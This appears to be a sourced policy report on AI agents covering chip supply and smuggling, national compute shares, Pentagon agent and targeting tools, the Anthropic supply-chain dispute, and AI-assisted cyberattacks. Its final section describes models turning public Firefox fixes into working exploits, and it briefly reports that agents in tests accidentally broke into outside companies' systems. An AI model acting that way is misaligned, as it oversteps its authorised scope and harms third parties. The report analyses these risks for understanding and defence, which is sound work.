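*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Foreign cloud companies can also run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has dropped a planned control on exporting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so American policy now relies mainly on controlling chips.

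A change in policy on direct chip sales could matter more than any of these. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would have provided more AI computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so those exports would also have been over three times Huawei's estimated output for the year. China's own choices matter too. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist.

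### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia reported sending only $0.6 billion worth to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The servers' declared prices, $80,000 to $150,000 each, are typical of AI servers. The gap fits the pattern of known smuggling cases but doesn't prove smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree.

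Nanos and colleagues found an even larger mismatch, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sends it. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues still think many of the servers contained AI chips, because recent shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000.

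Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all China's AI computing power. With the median estimate, China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, around 13% of the world's stock. Its share would be 11% with the low estimate and 19% with the high one. Even then, the United States would have almost four times as much computing power as China, if the US share was 72%.

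The total has probably grown since then. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 and its supporting equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power about a million H100s, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. None of these estimates includes rented chips outside China. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a firm that rents out such chips and operates data centres from Singapore. Investigators have looked into whether its chips ended up in China, which the company denies.

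Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026, it intercepted $12.2 million of servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Their value is less than 0.5% of the trade gap Juniewicz found, so seizures on this scale would barely change China's share.

### How many chips can China make?

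Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much slower, so Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power in total as Nvidia's.

High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory alone. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

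Huawei's position is somewhat better for running agents than for training models, because agents depend heavily on how fast chips can read their memory. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as many operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but reads its memory only twice as fast. Adding up Epoch AI's figures for each type of chip suggests that the combined memory speed of Huawei's 2026 output is up to about 8% of Nvidia's, while the percentage for computing power is half that. This calculation treats every Nvidia chip as a B300, although some are faster. Huawei's less mature software probably offsets part of this advantage.

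Chinese planners are aiming for much more. Hart reports an official target of 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual Chinese measure, it equals the computing power of about 10 million H100 chips. The world could have nearly four times that much by the end of 2026 if the global stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate.

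#### The Horinger data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI judged when each building began operating from signs in satellite images, such as blurred cooling fans and parked cars, and estimated the computing power from the cooling equipment and company statements.

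That is only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger grew from 19,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 by early 2028. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in the same region. Each is equivalent to about half an H100, so together they would roughly match Horinger's present capacity. They would also use up half of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

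### Electricity and supply shocks

China has an advantage in electricity because it generates more than twice as much as the United States, but it also needs more for the same amount of computing. The Chinese data centre at Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, around three times as much as a data centre with Nvidia's B200s.

On the estimates above, chips shipped through 2027 would need 100 to 150 gigawatts. If 72% of them went to the United States, the country would need 72 to 108 gigawatts, more than the 50 that Dean forecast for American AI data centres. If it could power only half its chips while China powered all of its own, the American lead would shrink from about seven to one to less than four to one. Companies would probably send some of the idle chips to countries with spare electricity, where the chips would still run agents but would no longer count as American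 by location.

China is also more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors of all kinds. Stewart explains that for every $1,000 Chinese buyers spend on goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. Epoch AI therefore puts China's exposure at about 2.7 times the American level. If chip prices rose by 10% and sellers passed on the full increase, prices would rise by about 0.15% in China and 0.06% in the United States. A physical shortage could do far more damage, because a missing chip can stop a factory from finishing a car.

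This measure covers whole economies, so it does not show which country would lose more agents. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, while Huawei increasingly uses a Chinese manufacturer. A blockade or war that stopped Taiwanese production would therefore cut off most new American AI chips but fewer of China's. The United States would keep its lead at first because existing chips would still work, but the lead would narrow as those chips aged.

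### How much are American and Chinese agents used?

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Stewart gives annualised revenue of $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. The total is $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for the two American companies.

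The gap in use is probably smaller than the gap in revenue, because Chinese models are much cheaper. If all this revenue came from selling tokens, at the price of Kimi K2.6 for the Chinese companies and GPT-5.5 for the American ones, the Chinese companies would be selling almost 80% as many tokens as the American ones. That is a generous upper estimate, since Chinese companies also make money from advertising, consumer apps and licences, and many American models cost less than GPT-5.5.

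Chinese developers also miss out on much of the revenue from their open-weight models, because anyone can run a published model without buying access from its developer. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are helping these models spread. The release of one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, set off a debate in Washington in the summer of 2026 over how to respond (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). An agent that uses a Chinese model on American chips counts toward the American share of computing power, so national shares of chips do not measure whose models people use.

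China's State Council also set adoption targets in August 2025, calling for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal is vague, since it combines software with devices and sets no minimum level of use. If it meant that 70% of China's roughly 730 million workers used an agent for an hour a day, spread evenly over an eight-hour working day, about 64 million agents would have to run at once. According to the table, China could not run that many agents on frontier models, but it could run about three times that many on DeepSeek's.

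### Europe, the Gulf and India

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to MUFG. That is enough for at most 1.5 to 8.5 million of the projected frontier agents, or about 95 million on DeepSeek. Germany and France used to be leaders in supercomputing but have only a marginal share of large AI clusters. Far more agents may work for Europeans than run in Europe, because European companies can rent American models and chips. Their supply then depends on American companies and law. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

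The Gulf states have money and energy, and they have attracted some of the largest projects outside the United States and China. In May 2025, companies from the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is enough to power about 3 million B200 chips at 1.7 kilowatts each. If each chip could run as many agents as a GB300, the campus could run roughly 1 to 3 million frontier agents, or 60 to 90 million on DeepSeek. American companies will use much of the campus, so the Emirates would control fewer agents than that.

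Gulf countries still need American permission, because the November rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes them. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

India needs agents more urgently than one would guess from its stock of chips, because its technology and outsourcing companies employ more than 5 million people whose work agents might take over. About 1.2 million agents running nonstop would work as many hours as those employees. Running that many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would take roughly 40,000 to 60,000 GB300s. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for the similar B300, the chips would cost about $2 billion. With a frontier model, the cost would be about $50 to $140 billion.

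The Indian government had pooled about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, which it rents out at subsidised prices. If all of them were H100s, the pool could run only about 30,000 to 45,000 DeepSeek agents, because these older chips are much worse at agent work. Private companies are building far larger data centres, including a $15 billion Google project in Andhra Pradesh. The new American rule does not single out India, so the country could attract some of the projects that have stalled in Malaysia.

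### Countries with few chips

A country can use agents without having its own data centres. The hardware for a DeepSeek agent costs about 10 cents an hour, so running one nonstop would cost about $900 a year. It would work as many hours as four full-time employees. Many businesses in poor countries could afford that, even after a provider added its profit. A frontier agent would cost $17,000 to $61,000 a year, far more than most of those businesses' employees earn.

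A chip shortage would hurt these customers first, because providers would give priority to those who pay most. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as the limit on the whole AI buildout and argues that the United States should direct every chip to its most valuable use. Such a policy would leave few chips for countries that can't outbid American companies or offer the US government something it wants.

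Open-weight models give such countries some protection. Once a university or ministry has downloaded a model, the developer cannot withdraw it, and sensitive data can stay in the country. Small versions can run on an ordinary computer, though they are weaker and each machine can support only a few sessions. For stronger agents, most governments will have to rent chips abroad and accept that a foreign government could cut them off. The November rule, for example, gave data centres 90 days to get a licence or end their large Chinese contracts.

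## What could armed forces do with many more agents?

Much military work is office work, such as reading reports, drafting plans, ordering spare parts and writing software, and agents could do some of it. A headquarters with enough agents would have far more working hours available than its staff could supply.

The extra working hours would be cheap. If a planning staff of 20 people wanted 100 times its present hours, or 80,000 hours a week, about 480 agents running nonstop could supply them. At the earlier estimate of $2 to $7 an hour for a Fable 5 agent, the hardware would cost about $160,000 to $560,000 a week. But sensors, munitions, secure computers and commanders' attention do not increase with the number of agents, so the value of the extra hours depends on the task.

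### Software agents and autonomous weapons

A software agent works on a computer network and produces documents, code or messages. An autonomous weapon is a drone, missile or other device that can select and attack a target without a person's approval. Chip supply limits the number of software agents, while factory capacity limits the number of weapons, so cheaper computing does not by itself give a country more drones.

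Few weapons use agents today. Most AI in weapons follows fixed rules, and nobody has yet documented a weapon with every autonomous function, according to *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Fewer than 1% of Ukraine's drones used AI in 2024, though those that did were reportedly up to four times as effective as the others.

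The Pentagon also manages autonomous warfare and software agents separately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The department's Chief Digital and AI Office is mainly responsible for software agents.

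Software agents and weapons can still be part of one system. For example, an agent might propose a target that a drone then attacks. Rickli and Knappe also report that Ukrainian manufacturers are adding language models to drone navigation software, which could let an operator give spoken orders such as "enter the building".

### How much does the Pentagon use agents?

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened an AI platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. In the spring of 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing what it should do. In its announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department offered the tool to all 3 million personnel and suggested uses such as writing after-action reports and analysing financial data.

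The best-known figures for this tool come from *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One. It reports that staff built more than 40,000 custom agents in the first week and have since deployed more than half a million. Official figures are consistent with this. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's total of 103,000 as of mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch. In June, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) put the number at "hundreds of thousands".

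These totals count agents that people have set up. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense also said that people used them in about 180,000 sessions a week. A session meant one person using one agent once, so the average agent was used less than twice a week. If each session lasted between ten minutes and an hour, about 180 to 1,100 agents would have been running at any moment. Even if use has since grown fivefold along with the number of agents, the Pentagon's custom agents are a tiny part of the few million probably running worldwide.

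More people use the platform's chatbots. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes an official who said in September that 1.7 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it almost every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than that total. The two cannot both be up-to-date counts of individual people, because the total should include everyone who used the platform that week.

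#### The need for secure computers

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work so far, although some of it is sensitive. Officials plan to extend frontier models to secret and top-secret networks. Until they do, the platform's agents can't read the classified reports that much intelligence analysis and war planning depend on.

Armed forces can do secret work only on computers that the government has approved for it, so they cannot simply rent idle commercial chips. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that "we don't have the capacity" and that the shortage extended across the industry. Stanley wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough.

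On the earlier estimates, running one Fable 5 agent nonstop for each of the department's 3 million personnel would take 3 to 9 million GB300 chips. With a model that needs as little compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would take 100,000 to 150,000. The department therefore can't yet give everyone a frontier agent, but it could afford a few hundred for each important headquarters if it could house the chips securely.

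### Intelligence analysis

Armed forces collect far more information than their analysts can examine. Rickli and Knappe note that an F-35 fighter produces terabytes of data per flight. With a hundred times the staff hours, an intelligence service could examine every image and intercepted message instead of a small selection, and check each new report against years of old ones.

US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo around the world, used AI for a modest version of this work during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Its political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of diplomatic cables, so technical staff built a tool that picked out the ones likely to affect the command, such as those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

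Extra analysis cannot make up for missing observations. If a satellite photographs a port twice a day, a thousand agents will have the same two pictures as one analyst, with no record of what happened in between. An enemy can also fool them all with the same decoy, especially if they are copies of one model.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose agents examine a million images a day, of which 100 show a hidden missile launcher. If they recognise 95% of the launchers but also report one in 1% of the other images, they will raise about 10,100 alarms, and more than 99% will be false. These figures are invented, but false alarms swamp real ones in the same way whenever the target is rare. More agents could recheck the alarms, but checking them with a different kind of sensor would help more.

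Accuracy can also fall in wartime. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), gives the example of software that is trained on European or winter images of tanks and then has to find tanks in a desert. The software may report high confidence even when it is wrong.

### Planning and war games

Much of the air force's planning process could be automated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that planning a day of air strikes takes 72 hours. Staff choose targets, decide which weapons suit them, assign aircraft and crews, and write the orders. They fix the target list 36 hours before the mission because a late addition can force changes throughout the plan.

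Assigning the aircraft and weapons takes 12 to 18 hours of the 72-hour cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut this to a few hours, including human review. If "a few" means three, the whole cycle would take 57 to 63 hours. Shortening it further would require changes to other steps. The greatest benefit may be flexibility, since software could work out how to fit in a new target without disrupting the rest of the plan.

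With a hundred times the hours, planners could also prepare for many more possible enemy actions and test each plan in a simulated war. A Pentagon programme called Thunderforge is trying this with agents from Scale AI, a company that sells AI systems to the military. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that draws on Scale AI's promotional material, reports that agents can build a simulation in hours instead of weeks. In a test by an unnamed research organisation, planning teams using the system analysed a mission 36% faster than teams without it, and at least as well.

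A gain of 36% is useful but tiny compared with a hundredfold increase in hours. People still had to discuss the mission and agree on an analysis, and extra agents might not have sped that up. A commander can seriously compare only a few plans, however many the staff produce.

Running more simulations does not correct a false assumption. If planners wrongly assume that an enemy will surrender once it loses its air defences, 10,000 simulated wars built on that assumption will all contain the same error. Agents could help by testing different assumptions, but people would still have to decide which were realistic.

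### Logistics

The clearest reports of time saved come from logistics. Data specialists at Transportation Command worked beside operations staff during the Iran war and produced 33 apps in the first two weeks. One app summarises the previous day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours.

The command supplied these figures itself. The saving is smaller than it sounds. If the old report took three hours, the app saves 12 to 15 working hours a day, so a week of daily reports saves about as much time as two full-time employees work in a week. The commander gets the answer much sooner and can ask follow-up questions, which may matter more in a war.

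With many more agents, armed forces could track each unit's ammunition, predict when it would run out and plan deliveries before anyone asked. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that delivery companies such as UPS already use software to solve similar problems. They think the main obstacle is data, because many units keep records in their own spreadsheets or slides and some are reluctant to share them.

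Suppose a mission needs a missile that only specially qualified pilots may use. Planning software finds two suitable aircraft and two pilots, but the pilots' qualifications are in a file at the squadron, so somebody has to call and ask. Even a hundred agents could not tell whether the pilots were qualified without access to that file.

Better plans also cannot supply missing shells, trucks or drivers. If agents help artillery units find targets faster, the units will run out of ammunition sooner. The number of strikes would then depend on factories and supply routes, and agents could increase it only by sending the available ammunition where it was needed.

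### Software

Modern weapons depend on software, and some military systems still run on code that is decades old. Rickli and Knappe expect agents to write new code and update old systems within the next few years. With a hundred times the programming hours, an armed force could replace systems it had left alone because changing them was too expensive.

Automatic tests catch only the faults that somebody has thought to test for. A fault in an aircraft's flight controls can kill the pilot, so engineers must test such software on real equipment. The number of test aircraft and ranges will limit how quickly new versions enter service.

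Transportation Command asked its specialists for a first version of each app within 24 hours, then improved it with comments from users. This works for a dashboard because staff can spot a wrong number and report it, so agents are likely to speed up administrative software sooner than the software inside weapons. Army Cyber Command also plans a network-defence team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

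### Target proposals

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of tools that the software companies Palantir and Lumbra are building for commanders in the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own.

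The announcement describes the tool's purpose and promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* also cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token and so will make things up when a task needs more. This objection is weaker for agents than for chatbots, because agents can take many steps and hand calculations to ordinary software. It still applies when the model itself must judge an ambiguous image or report.

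Agent Network builds on Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines images, radar and other data on one screen. In 2022, 20 people using Maven at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

That hundredfold saving is weak evidence of what agents will add. The corps had achieved it by 2022, before language-model agents were in common use, and may already have made the easiest savings. The comparison also includes the effects of nearly two decades of other improvements in sensors and networks.

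#### The first day of the Iran war

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a pace people could not have reached alone. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude, proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance.

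The total is poor evidence of how fast AI can find new targets. Armed forces prepare target lists in peacetime, and some of these targets may have been on a list for years. US forces also needed enough ships, aircraft and missiles in the region to make 1,000 strikes, and a system that proposed 100,000 targets a day would not have reduced that need.

### When human approval becomes a formality

The US military's main safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper said during the Iran war that humans would always decide what to shoot. But a person's approval is a safeguard only if they have time to find mistakes. The table shows how much review time a team of 20, the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps team, would have if each person worked a 12-hour shift and did nothing else. The table is illustrative and doesn't describe how US forces review targets.

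| Proposals a day | Time for each, with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 14 |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 139 |
| 100,000 | 9 seconds | 1,389 |

At 100,000 proposals a day, even a ten-minute check of each would need about 1,400 people, not far below the 2,000 who did the targeting work in 2003. Reviewers could ask agents to discard the weakest proposals first, but then no person would look at most of the agents' decisions.

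When agents propose more strikes, the number of mistaken strikes approved can grow faster than the number proposed. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors in 1,000 proposals would approve 10 wrong ones. If the number of proposals rises to 10,000 and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, they would approve 400. A shortage of munitions might prevent most of those strikes, but the rest could still waste weapons or kill civilians.

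People also tend to trust a computer's answer more than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop cross-checking information because they assume the system has already done it. Commanders who see how quickly the software works may also cut the time and staff for decisions that still need human judgement.

Witnesses raised the same concern in Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting, though the strike does not by itself show that AI was at fault.

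People have also made serious targeting errors. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could reduce civilian deaths or increase them, depending on how well armed forces set it up and supervise it. Agents could, for example, use some of their extra hours to look for signs of civilians near each target.

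Armed forces could test whether approval still works by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers caught a smaller share as the number of proposals rose, commanders would know where to limit that number. Better screens and training may help too. Keeping track of the agents themselves is a separate difficulty. One intelligence security official told Defense One that governing all the agents the department's offices are starting to use would be nearly impossible.

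### What is known about China's military?

China's armed forces publish much less about their use of AI than the Pentagon does, so the evidence is thin. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite work by journalists and researchers on Chinese experiments with AI tools for battlefield and strategic decisions. Scale AI claims that China is building forces with automated "command brains", but it uses the claim to argue for faster American spending on products like its own.

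In the most specific example, from Rickli and Knappe, a Chinese university team reportedly used DeepSeek to produce 10,000 military simulation scenarios in 48 seconds. If each scenario were 500 tokens long, that would take about 3,000 sessions running at once, each writing 35 tokens a second. The scenarios may instead have been very short, or the model may have written a program that generated variations. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person about four working weeks. The result shows that China can generate scenarios quickly, but it doesn't show whether they are realistic or whether commanders use them.

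A shortage of computing power is unlikely to prevent China's military from using agents for staff work. The military has about 2 million active personnel, and giving each of them an agent would use about 1% of the 190 million DeepSeek agents that China's share of chips could run in the earlier projection. The military can also run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own networks.

Data may be a bigger constraint. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have little recent combat experience for building realistic simulations or testing an agent's advice. American forces have more, although much of it comes from wars against weaker opponents.

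### The argument over "agentic warfare"

Some advocates expect agents to change war as much as tanks did. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, argue that the first country to use agents throughout its armed forces will have an overwhelming advantage. They describe agents that would revise war plans through the night and offer commanders new options in seconds, whereas many decisions now take one to three days. The article discloses that Tadross and Strohmeyer work for Scale AI, which gives them a commercial interest.

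Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) makes a similar case, comparing faster decisions to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The company wants commanders to be "on the loop", setting goals and supervising agents without approving every action. Where jamming cuts communications, some systems might have to run on their own for long periods. Scale AI also insists on realistic testing, because commanders should not hand authority to a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

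CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes smaller headquarters in which agents do much of the staff work. Large, centralised staffs are slow, and China plans to disrupt them with long-range missiles and electronic attacks. A headquarters of 50 people is easier to hide and move than one of 500. This is one of the better arguments for military agents, since it does not depend on agents being brilliant planners. But a small headquarters would be in serious trouble if it lost its connection to the agents and had too few staff to do the work by hand.

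Rickli and Knappe are more cautious, describing many real-world uses of agents as experimental and the results so far as limited. They expect that connecting agents to classified systems will take time, and note that earlier technologies were also supposed to give commanders a clear view of the battlefield but created new confusion. An enemy can cancel out an agent's speed advantage by feeding false information to its sensors.

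The disagreement is partly about what holds armed forces back. Agents could make a very large difference if the main problem is slow decisions, but quicker decisions will help much less if the problem is a lack of missiles, ships or reliable information. Unlike a chess player, a commander cannot see the whole battlefield and needs fuel to move forces.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the cautious side. Scale AI notes that Ukraine developed new technology much faster than Russia could counter it. This helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, but the front lines barely moved. Speed may matter more in the opening days of a war, when one side can still destroy forces that the other has not had time to move.

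Advocates were right that adoption would be rapid. Little more than a year after the article by Jensen and colleagues, the Pentagon had hundreds of thousands of custom agents and a tool that proposes targets. However, most public evidence of benefits so far is of faster reports, planning and targeting, and none of it shows that agents have produced better strategy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

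Armed forces that rely on commercial models also face limits set by the companies that own them. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

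The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth's department ordered staff to remove them within 180 days. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

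The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. A commander also needs to know that a tool will remain available during a war. Anthropic can reply that any company may decide what it sells, and that the government was free to buy from a competitor. Refusing to sell for certain uses is also different from sabotage, which the word "risk" might suggest.

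#### Where the court cases stand

Two cases are under way because the government used two different laws, according to Anthropic's court brief (2026). In August, the California court ruled against the government and called the record behind its actions "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal. A week later, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

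The government won the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

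In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force then.

#### What the dispute means for larger numbers of agents

Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but they did not obviously prevent Claude from proposing targets for people to approve. If reports of Claude's role in the Iran war are correct, the military was using it to propose targets just as the government was ordering its removal. The two uses are harder to tell apart if people approve proposals after only a few seconds.

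Armed forces also become more dependent on a supplier as they use more agents. A headquarters that uses a model to summarise documents can manage without it for a while, but one that has cut its staff and relies on agents for most of its planning could lose most of its working capacity at once if a company withdrew the model or the government banned it.

The Pentagon has started to spread this risk. In August it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, alongside Google's Gemini, and an official said it wanted to avoid depending on one company (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Switching models still takes work because staff have to retest their agents on the new one. The department could also run open-weight models on its own computers, but the agents would be weaker.

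## Would many more agents favour cyber attackers or defenders?

The number of agents will probably matter soonest in hacking. Searching for flaws in a program takes only a copy of the program and enough computing power, whereas a military planning staff with a hundred times the working hours still needs ships and missiles. The search also divides easily into separate jobs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran many AI searches at once and gave each a single file to examine, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

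It is also easy to check whether an attack has worked. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox into attacks that could read and write a file on a test system. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000, and the model succeeded in only two cases. A computer could recognise the successes without human help, so even with that many failures, each success cost only about $2,000. The attacks were crude and worked only in Anthropic's test environment. Agents have improved quickly since then, and several accidentally broke into outside companies' systems during tests later in the year.

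### The race to fix a flaw

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. When developers find one, they write a fix, publish it and send users an update. The published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the update remains vulnerable. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

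Working backwards from a software fix to an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview did it without help for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The model also succeeded with 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Real attackers must still find victims, reach them and avoid detection.

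The table illustrates how faster attacks affect users. It assumes that a developer publishes fixes at random times during the week and ships an update every seventh day. Each figure is the average number of days during which a finished attack exists but the user has not installed the fix. The two-week figure for a human expert is invented, while the times for agents come from an Epoch AI experiment on Firefox.

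| When the user installs the update | Human expert, 14 days | Agent, 48 hours | Agent, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| A week later | 0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 90 days later | 80 | 92 | 93 |

Faster attacks matter most to careful users, who used to be safe if they updated within a week. People who wait three months to update were already exposed for most of that time. They are affected more by cheaper attacks, which many more attackers can now afford.

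### The Firefox experiment

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested what an attacker with little skill could do. The test used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours to work and only the information that was public when that version came out.

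GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would also have to pay some of this, but only once. Spread over a year of weekly releases, $100,000 would add about $1,900 to each attack.

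Besides the published fixes, every attack on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

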